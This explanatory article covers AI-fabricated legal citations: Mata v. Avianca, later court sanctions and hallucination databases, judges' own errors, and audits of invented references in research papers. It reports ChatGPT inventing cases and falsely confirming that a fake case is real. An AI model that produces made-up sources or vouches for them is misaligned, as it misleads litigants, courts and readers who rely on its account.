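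Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about thirty years, did the research and wrote the brief. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it replied in general terms without citing a case. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and to "show me more cases". As Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Each request implied that such cases existed. Naboulsi's experiment with requests for citations later showed a similar effect.

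*Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023) quotes a long passage from Varghese. In the passage, the court describes the passengers' argument that a bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit, replies "We agree", and cites the bankruptcy code and several older cases. A casual reader would find nothing odd in it. LoDuca later testified that he had read the brief for flow and grammar and had not looked up any of its cases.

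Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases cited in the brief and, in a reply filed on 15 March, wrote that they could not find most of them and named seven. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief or explained it. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to produce nine opinions. He warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not comply.

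LoDuca asked for an extra week, falsely saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April he filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with the text of eight opinions. In it, LoDuca said that the copies came from an "online database", which he did not name, and might be incomplete. He also admitted that he could not find the ninth opinion, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines. ChatGPT had generated six of the eight texts. Most of the real cases in the brief did not support the points for which they were cited. Castel found that only one did so fully and another did so in part.

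In *Order to Show Cause* on 4 May, Castel (2023) called this "an unprecedented circumstance" and told LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Three weeks later, Schwartz (2023) made the first admission in *Affidavit*, stating that he had found the six cases through ChatGPT and had not intended to deceive anyone. Avianca's lawyers had first questioned the cases ten weeks before the affidavit.

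### What was real in Varghese and what was not

The text of Varghese named three real judges, with Adalberto Jordan as its author and Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham as the other panel members. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit. Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth, but judges sometimes sit on another circuit's panel as visitors, so his name alone didn't show that the opinion was fake. The docket number, 18-13694, was also real, but the court had assigned it to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told Castel that no party named Varghese had appeared there since at least 2010, when the court's electronic filing system began.

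The citation was also false, as were those for several older cases that Varghese cited as precedent. The table compares five invented cases with the real ones that Castel found at the same citations.

| Invented case | Real case at that place |
|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
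| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life, 772 F.3d 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
| Gen. Wire Spring v. O'Neal Steel, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | United States v. Clerkley, 556 F.2d 709 (4th Cir. 1977) |

The year is right in all five rows, and the court is right in three. Thirteen appeals courts share the Federal Reporter, so random numbers would rarely match the court in three rows out of five. ChatGPT had probably learned which volumes go with which years, and it may have attached new names to fragments of real citations. In four rows, though, the page cited as the start of the invented case falls partway through another opinion.

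Zicherman is a partial exception, because the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996. It concerned the damages available to a dead passenger's relatives and did not discuss bankruptcy. Varghese also cited some real cases under their correct names and numbers, but credited them with statements they do not contain. One of these, In re Rimstat, is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct under Rule 11, which Castel later applied to Schwartz and LoDuca.

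A careful reader could have caught the fake without a database. The text begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. After losing in the trial court, he files for one type of bankruptcy as a tactic, but later he is in another type. The airline is also bankrupt, in China. Many quotation marks have no partner, and the text stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". These faults were not visible in the short passage in the brief and appeared only when the lawyers had to file a longer text.

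Two of the other opinions had similar faults. Miller v. United Airlines applied a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a domestic flight to Colorado Springs. It also described a 1992 United bankruptcy, of which Castel found no public record. Petersen v. Iran Air confused Washington, D.C., with Washington state and cited itself as precedent. The brief cited it as holding that state courts can hear claims like Mata's, but one sentence in the filed text calls that argument "unavailing".

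### The lawyers' explanation

Neumeister (2023), in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*, reports Schwartz's main defence at the hearing on 8 June: "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases." This is a fairly believable explanation of the original mistake. His firm worked mostly in state courts and subscribed only to the research service Fastcase, which gave it limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT before and took it for "a super search engine". Neumeister also quotes Daniel Shin, a researcher at William & Mary Law School, who called the case the first documented instance of possible misconduct by a lawyer using generative AI.

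Schwartz had other ways to check. He testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation. According to Techdirt's *The Sanctions Hearing For ChatGPT Using Lawyers… Did Not Go Well*, he also admitted that he could use LexisNexis, another large legal database, through his local bar association but had never signed on. He had searched for Varghese and failed to find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the March brief or only before the April affidavit, but Castel concluded that either way he had filed a document with the court after the search failed.

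Schwartz said he had thought the case might be unpublished, on appeal or hard to access. But his citation was to the Federal Reporter, a series of published opinions. He also testified that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a lawyer with thirty years in litigation would think this, and Schwartz gave the correct meaning later in the same hearing.

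Schwartz's account of his research also changed. In the affidavit, he wrote that he had used ChatGPT "to supplement the legal research performed". Under questioning, he agreed that he had done all his research with ChatGPT, apart from an unsuccessful attempt to use Fastcase and a check that confirmed two of the cases.

He also submitted screenshots of his questions to ChatGPT about the cases. KSL's *Lawyer apologizes for fake court citations from ChatGPT* quotes one question, "is varghese a real case", and reports that the chatbot said it was. In his affidavit, he presented these exchanges as a reason he had trusted the cases. In June, however, Schwartz declared that he had asked the question only after Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake. If so, the answer cannot have misled him in March or April. Asking earlier would not have been much of a check either,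 because ChatGPT generated its answer the same way it had generated the case.

The firm's lawyer told Castel that the filing "resulted from carelessness, not bad faith". The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawyers submitted bogus caselaw created by ChatGPT. A judge fined them $5,000* quotes a statement the firm made after losing, which still called it "a good faith mistake". That description fits Schwartz's part in the March brief much better than his part in the April affidavit. By 25 April, Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, knew that the court could not find the cases either, and had himself failed to find the Zicherman case. LoDuca's false claim to be on vacation had nothing to do with misunderstanding a new technology.

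### Bad faith and the penalties

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, after which Castel could have penalised merely unreasonable conduct. Because he raised the matter himself, precedent allowed him to sanction a lawyer only if he found subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer knew or intended. Conscious avoidance, which means deliberately not confirming something one knows is very probably true, counts as knowledge for this purpose.

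Castel found that LoDuca had read none of the cases in the brief he signed, had sworn to the April affidavit without any basis, and had lied about his vacation. He found that Schwartz had strong reason to think that Varghese and Zicherman did not exist, avoided confirming it, and hid his failure to find Varghese. He also held Schwartz's shifting accounts against him. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been only "objectively unreasonable", and that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

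Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, which they owed jointly. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what will deter repetition, and Castel chose a modest one because the lawyers had no disciplinary record, had not acted for money and seemed sincerely remorseful, the publicity had already hurt them, and the firm had arranged training. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs.

He also ordered them to write within two weeks to Mata and to every judge the six opinions falsely named as an author. Each judge's letter had to include the sanctions order, the hearing transcript and the opinion credited to that judge. Merken notes in *New York lawyers sanctioned for using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief* (2023) that all of these judges were real. Castel did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". The lawyers apologised anyway to Mata and seven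 judges, as Konnath reported in *Attys Behind ChatGPT Fiasco Apologize To Client, 7 Judges* (2023).

### The harms that Castel listed

The first two harms on Castel's list are practical. The opposing side wastes time and money exposing the fakes, and the court loses time it needs for other work. Both happened in Mata. Avianca's lawyers searched for cases that did not exist, and Castel ran his own search, questioned another court's clerk and held a hearing.

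The third harm is that a client may miss out on arguments based on real precedents. Mata lost his case the same day, when Castel dismissed it as filed too late. But Castel held that nothing can pause the treaty's two-year limit, so honest research would probably not have saved the claim.

Castel also saw potential harm to the reputation of judges and courts "falsely invoked as authors of the bogus opinions". Anyone who believed the text of Varghese would think Judge Jordan had written an incoherent opinion. Castel compared this with forging a judge's signature or a court's seal, which is a federal crime. The fake opinions had neither, so he concluded that the lawyers had not broken that law, but he thought their conduct raised similar concerns. An invented case can also harm the parties it names. Varghese described China Southern, a real airline, as having turned away a passenger and gone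 bankrupt.

Fake opinions can also spread to other documents. The lawyers defending the firm against sanctions accidentally listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

The last two harms concern the legal system as a whole. Castel wrote that fake opinions promote cynicism about lawyers and courts, and that a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. He cited no example of either. The second harm is the reverse of Chris Moran's worry about supposedly deleted Guardian articles, but should be easier to counter in law than in journalism, because the court that issued a ruling can confirm it, just as the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that Varghese was fake.

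## How courts responded after Mata v. Avianca

In April 2025, two years after Mata v. Avianca, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin was teaching a class in Paris about the limits of language models when he realised how little data existed on hallucinations in court. He started a public database of decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A month later, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it in a post of the same name, it held 116 cases from 12 countries. By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

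### What the database includes

Charlotin adds a decision to his database when a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out cases where there is only an allegation, apart from a few he includes as a judgment call. Most entries involve invented case law, but some involve false quotations from real cases, misdescribed rulings or invented exhibits. The total leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about.

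Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it listed 2,184 cases. The United States had 1,492 of them, partly because its court records are easier to search. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by the download date.

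Most of these lawyers probably work in small practices. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 US cases from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. She describes the American profession as dominated by small practices, so the figures do not show that a lawyer in a small practice is more likely to make the mistake. Large firms have made it too, including Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, which apologised to a court in April 2026 for false citations in a filing.

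Courts often can't tell which AI system produced a false citation, or whether one did. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". In State v. Smith, a criminal appeal from December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but said that no generative AI had written that section. Her denial does not prove that AI wasn't used, and the court did not decide where the cases came from. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #22*, 2026).

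### Why the count is not a rate

We can't calculate a rate because nobody knows how many court filings were written with AI or how many of those contain false citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, gives a rough substitute by comparing about 955 documented US cases with some 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, or about one in 41,000.

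Clio's figure underestimates how often AI misleads people in court. The numerator includes only errors that someone caught, as Clio acknowledges, and the denominator includes millions of cases in which nobody used AI. FindLaw reports a study in which 18% of sampled complaints from 2026 tested positive for AI use. If that share held across all filings, dividing by AI-assisted cases alone would make Clio's figure more than five times as high, even before counting undetected errors.

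The count can also rise because judges have started to look up citations, or fall because they have stopped writing about a familiar problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Charlotin is less worried. He told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are many cases.

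### Warnings, fines and lost cases

The usual response is mild. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed at the end of May 2026, 17 ended with only a warning or an admonishment and 11 had no recorded outcome. Five imposed a fine or costs. The heavier penalties fall into five kinds:

| Response | Example | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fletcher v. Experian (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | $2,500 |
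| Opponent's costs | Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort (Alabama federal court, March 2026) | More than $55,000 in legal fees |
| Removal from the case | United States v. Farris (Sixth Circuit, April 2026) | Lawyer disqualified without pay |
| Dismissal | Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon federal court, December 2025) | Claims dismissed for good |
| Referral for discipline | State v. Smith (Nebraska Supreme Court, December 2026) | Lawyer referred to the court's disciplinary counsel |

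Courts often combine penalties. In Whiting v. City of Athens, a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in one side's briefs and listed them in a seven-page appendix, according to eDiscovery Today's *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case* (2026). The court had ordered the two lawyers to explain themselves and to say who wrote the briefs. On 13 March 2026, it fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. It also sent the order to the chief judge, who could start disciplinary proceedings.

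The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers for fake citations without expressly finding that they had used AI. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court reasoned that no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. Under this rule, a court does not have to establish what software a lawyer used.

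In Heimkes, the Alabama lawyer filed several documents with fabricated citations, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the judge required him for twelve months to file a copy of the order in every case in which he appeared, and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. On the same day, another federal judge in Alabama disqualified a lawyer and his firm from Rivera v. Triad Properties, suspended the lawyer from that court for three months and awarded more than $47,000 in fees.

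The largest penalty for a US lawyer in the database came from a family's dispute over an Oregon winery. In Couvrette, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs over five months, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). They then deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supported, which the judge called a cover-up. The total of $110,204.38 consisted of a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*. A local lawyer who had taken too little part in the case owed 15% of the fees. The ABA Journal quotes the judge, Mark Clarke, as calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The penalty was also far above the median, which is $3,000 among the 158 US lawyers' cases for which the database gives a dollar figure.

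Dismissal punishes the client as well as the lawyer, and Oregon's courts have differed on whether to impose it. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals declined to dismiss an appeal over fabricated authority. Instead, it ordered the lawyers to pay the $8,044.25 their opponent had spent answering the brief and the court's questions about it. Six weeks later, the state's Supreme Court dismissed a petition over AI-generated false citations in its first ruling on the subject, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

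Even if an award of costs deters nobody, it repays the person who had to look for cases that don't exist. In July 2026, the winning side in a Texas bankruptcy case billed 44.6 hours, or $29,877, after a lawyer filed motions with invented authority, and the judge awarded nearly $30,000. Judges cannot recover the cost of their own time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes one Texas federal judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

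### Credit for admitting the mistake

Later courts have agreed with Castel that early honesty counts in a lawyer's favour. In Fletcher, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in Lnu v. Blanche and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court suggested that it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first filed a correction.

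The law firm Buchalter received no formal sanction for citing hallucinated cases in a trademark dispute. One of its lawyers took responsibility and the firm promised to train the others, according to the *ABA Journal* report *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*.

The penalty still depends a good deal on the judge, though, and leniency does not always require candour. In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan looked up Taylor v. Hott, which a government lawyer had cited as a Sixth Circuit case to argue that the court could not review a detained immigrant's bond. At that citation he found a commercial dispute, Atkins v. CGI Technologies. He concluded that AI had probably produced the reference but imposed no sanction, and UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* notes that the government did not respond. On the same day, two Seventh Circuit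 judges answered a brief full of false citations with a reminder to take care, while a third, David Hamilton, dissented and called for sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

### England and Wales

The leading English judgment, *Ayinde and Al-Haroun* (June 2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. The other was a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, but warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk them and that the most serious incidents could be referred to the police. It also held that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and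 barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

False citations continued, and in October 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling credited to a senior judge.

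A Crown prosecutor also cited an invented case to the High Court, whose judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so a lawyer can now come across an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot.

### False citations by judges

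In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced orders they had issued that contained false material. After Senator Chuck Grassley demanded an explanation, they told him in letters that staff members had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft the orders.

A false citation does more damage in a ruling than in a brief, because a ruling decides someone's rights and other courts may follow it. Invented cases can also pass from a brief into a ruling. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed the judgment in H.C. v. Contreras, a case involving one fabricated precedent. Charlotin's entry for the case lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI. His list for January 2026 includes a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, with four fabricated cases.

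American courts rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes, as Avianca's lawyers did in Mata. This fails if neither side checks. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides cited cases that did not exist, leaving only the court to find the errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that reviewing an opponent's citations is a professional obligation as well as good strategy, and that lawyers must report substantial misconduct to the authorities.

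### New rules and old duties

Some courts have responded with rules about AI. The Fifth Circuit considered, but decided not to adopt, a rule for everyone who files a document, including non-lawyers. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), filers would have had to state either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. In May 2025, the federal court for southern Texas issued a standing order that warns lawyers and self-represented people not to use AI without checking its output.

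Judges also set requirements for individual offenders. The Ninth Circuit required the firm in Lnu to provide certifications for two years. A Georgia federal judge ordered a lawyer to attach to every document a sworn statement that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. A judge in Montana told a self-represented man to file a paper copy of every source he cited.

Florida's Supreme Court went further in late May 2026 and amended the rules for the whole state. According to UNC Law Library, filings there must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Because this wording covers the citations rather than the software, it avoids two weaknesses of disclosure rules. Lawyers may not know that a search engine or research service has used AI, and disclosing AI use does not show that the cases are real.

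Critics doubt that lawyers need any of this. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, and in July 2024 the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on lawyers' duties when they use AI. Clio argues that the duty to check covers AI for the same reason it covers a typist or junior lawyer. Decisions since Mata support this view, since judges have readily punished false citations under the old rules. In State v. Smith, the Nebraska court repeated that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI.

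The stronger argument for a new rule is that it reminds people of their duty when they file and reaches those who have never heard of Rule 11. It could also make penalties easier to justify. Castel had to find that the lawyers in Mata acted in bad faith, and a lawyer who has just signed a statement that every case exists would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk. Pfefferkorn expects such declarations to help somewhat but predicts that some lawyers will sign them and cite invented cases anyway.

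### Whether sanctions deter

In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, found that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. Within a year several courts had imposed sanctions of more than $50,000, mainly because opposing lawyers had learned to ask for their fees. Over the same period the number of cases grew faster than ever. Some lawyers repeated the mistake after a warning. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had been told that he had cited a made-up precedent. He promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", according to a justice's concurring opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

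Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to pay attention. But a growing number of cases does not prove that the fines failed, because lawyers were also using AI more. In a survey cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings tripled while false citations doubled, the number of false citations per AI-assisted filing would fall by a third even though the total rose.

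The count has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200. Some of the drop is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. Subtracting the four figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably do the same for late 2026.

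Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Sanctions might also explain it, since they were rising at the time. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is one way to separate the two explanations. Better models should help both groups, while the largest penalties threaten only lawyers' money and careers. In October 2025 the database held 114 US cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people, so lawyers made up 42%. They made up 39% of the roughly 1,200 cases added over the next twelve months. Heavier penalties seem to have changed the balance very little. The comparison is crude because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else, which would hide a deterrent effect.

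The errors are also changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that they now often involve false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Garner, who writes on legal language, calls Mata "the easy case" because a complete fabrication is easy to catch. If subtler errors come to light less often, the count of known cases will fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

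Penalties are also limited because they work only on lawyers who suspect that a citation may be false and weigh the effort of checking it. Schwartz told Castel that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. By 2026 few lawyers could say that, but many were using products made for legal research and may have trusted those more. In Farris, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, from the company behind the legal database Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. On the present evidence, sanctions have given lawyers a strong reason to admit mistakes quickly, but better software probably accounts for more of the fall in invented cases.

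### Invented cases in legal databases

When a judge punishes someone for citing a fake case, the decision usually names the case, and Westlaw and Lexis then publish the decision with the fake citation in it. Judge Castel attached the text of the fake Varghese opinion to his order in Mata, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, both services at first copied the opinion's full text into their databases and added links to the citations in it. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image of the pages and added a disclaimer.

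Westlaw and Lexis both now place a notice above any decision that discusses fake citations. Westlaw explains that the citations were "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and do not come from the court. Lexis calls them "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and does not mention AI, which suits cases like State v. Smith. Neither service intends to link fake citations, but both have sometimes linked one to the real case at the same volume and page. A reader who clicked the link would reach an unrelated opinion, as with The Atlantic's redirects.

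In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new warning symbol and planned to tell readers what kind of error each citation contains: a fictional case, a fictional name attached to a real citation, or a fictional quotation or holding credited to a real case. As of 5 June, Lexis's older notice appeared on 889 decisions and Westlaw's on 797, while Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases. State courts account for most of the difference.

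The precautions seem to have worked for Varghese. By then other courts had cited Mata between 265 and 289 times, depending on the service, but only one had cited Varghese, and it did so to describe the danger of invented cases.

### People without a lawyer

The notices are of little use to most people who represent themselves, because Westlaw and Lexis charge for access. These litigants can still look up US citations on free websites, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records, but they often see no reason to check. Lawyers learn in training that someone will check their citations, while a person who has asked a chatbot for help with an eviction or a dismissal may take a case name, court and year as proof that the chatbot has already looked the case up.

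After finding the case, they would still have to work out whether it helps them by reading the opinion, separating the ruling from the arguments that the judge rejected, and checking whether a later court had overturned it. Hicks observes that many people turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and Pfefferkorn points out that no amount of training for lawyers will reach them.

Judges generally make allowances for people who represent themselves. In the 50 decisions from May 2026, 22 of the 30 self-represented people received a warning or an admonishment or had no recorded outcome, and the three who had to pay owed $1,000 or less. In Florida, a federal magistrate judge recommended no sanctions for a man who had cited cases that the court could not find, partly because he had no lawyer and had tried to correct the mistake. But a California federal court permanently dismissed one person's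 claim against Wells Fargo in April 2026. The next month, a Florida appeals court barred another person from filing anything more without a lawyer, a condition that someone who cannot afford one may be unable to meet.

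## Invented references in published research

Charlotin's database can't show how common false citations are in court filings, but their frequency in scientific papers is easier to measure because many papers are free online and anyone can look up their references in a bibliographic database. In 2026, two research teams each published an audit of about 2.5 million papers. Both found a steep rise in invented references since 2023, but the rate per reference that one team found for the end of 2025 was roughly twenty times the other's.

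Authors can end up with invented references even when they start from real ones. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS published in September 2025. Its authors had Microsoft Copilot turn the PubMed identifiers (PMIDs) of the papers they wanted to cite into formatted references, and did not check the result. A PMID is an arbitrary number that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, gives a record, so a model that doesn't look it up has almost no way to tell which paper it identifies. Most of the references in the published article matched nothing in public databases, and PNAS retracted it in July 2026.

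### Measuring the excess over a baseline

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 111 million references from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles.

The team looked only for titles that belong to no real work. Software extracted each reference's title and searched for it in an index built from two bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This step matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, and a more careful extraction of the remaining titles cut it to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference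 if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

Many references that fail such a search are real. Databases don't cover every journal, and software misreads titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented after cautious manual checks. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. A later version corrected this, explaining that a space lost from a PDF can make a real identifier look invented and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a missing work.

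Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which unmatched references were invented. They measured the unmatched rate from 2020 to late 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The rate was fairly stable in those years, so they treated it as the normal level of error and took any excess as their estimate:

estimated share of invented references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

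For example, if 1.0% of a collection's references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%. The published figures come from a regression, but the logic is the same.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
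| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last figure in the PubMed Central row is for the whole collection, not the sample. If the trends held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

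The method can't show which individual references are invented. It also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors had started to cite more works that databases don't cover, the excess would include those too. That is less likely to explain the whole rise, because the rise is linked to AI writing. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models, and subfields with more AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. This is only a correlation, and careless authors might both use AI more and make more mistakes of other kinds.

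Zhao's team considers the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out references with a real title and false details. The Google Scholar step also lowers the estimate, because the software classifies an invented work as real once several papers have cited it.

### Which papers cite invented works, and whom they credit

Zhao and colleagues found that the growth was mainly in papers with a small share of unmatched references. If a handful of fraudulent authors had produced the whole increase by filling their papers with fakes, the growth would be in papers whose references are mostly unmatched. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.1. In PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The general pattern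 is what we would expect if authors ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all.

Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. The team counted the papers each last author had published by 2022 and compared authors within the same field and period. Those whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Newcomers know less of the literature and may not notice that a title is unfamiliar. But by 2025, the last authors who cited invented works were publishing about as much as the comparison group, because their output had grown much faster, about three times as fast on SSRN. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references, perhaps because fewer people read the draft.

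For arXiv, the team also examined the author names in invented references. These names were 22% less likely than names in real references to match an existing researcher, so some of the authors are probably invented as well. The names that did match belonged to people with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. They were also more often men's names, by 6.4 percentage points. Language models are most accurate about well-cited work, so it makes sense that their invented references also tend to name well-cited people.

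The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, though the evidence for this is weaker. If AI suggestions are the reason, they affect who gets cited much more than the number of invented references implies, because most of these papers cite far more real works than invented ones.

### What moderators and journals let through

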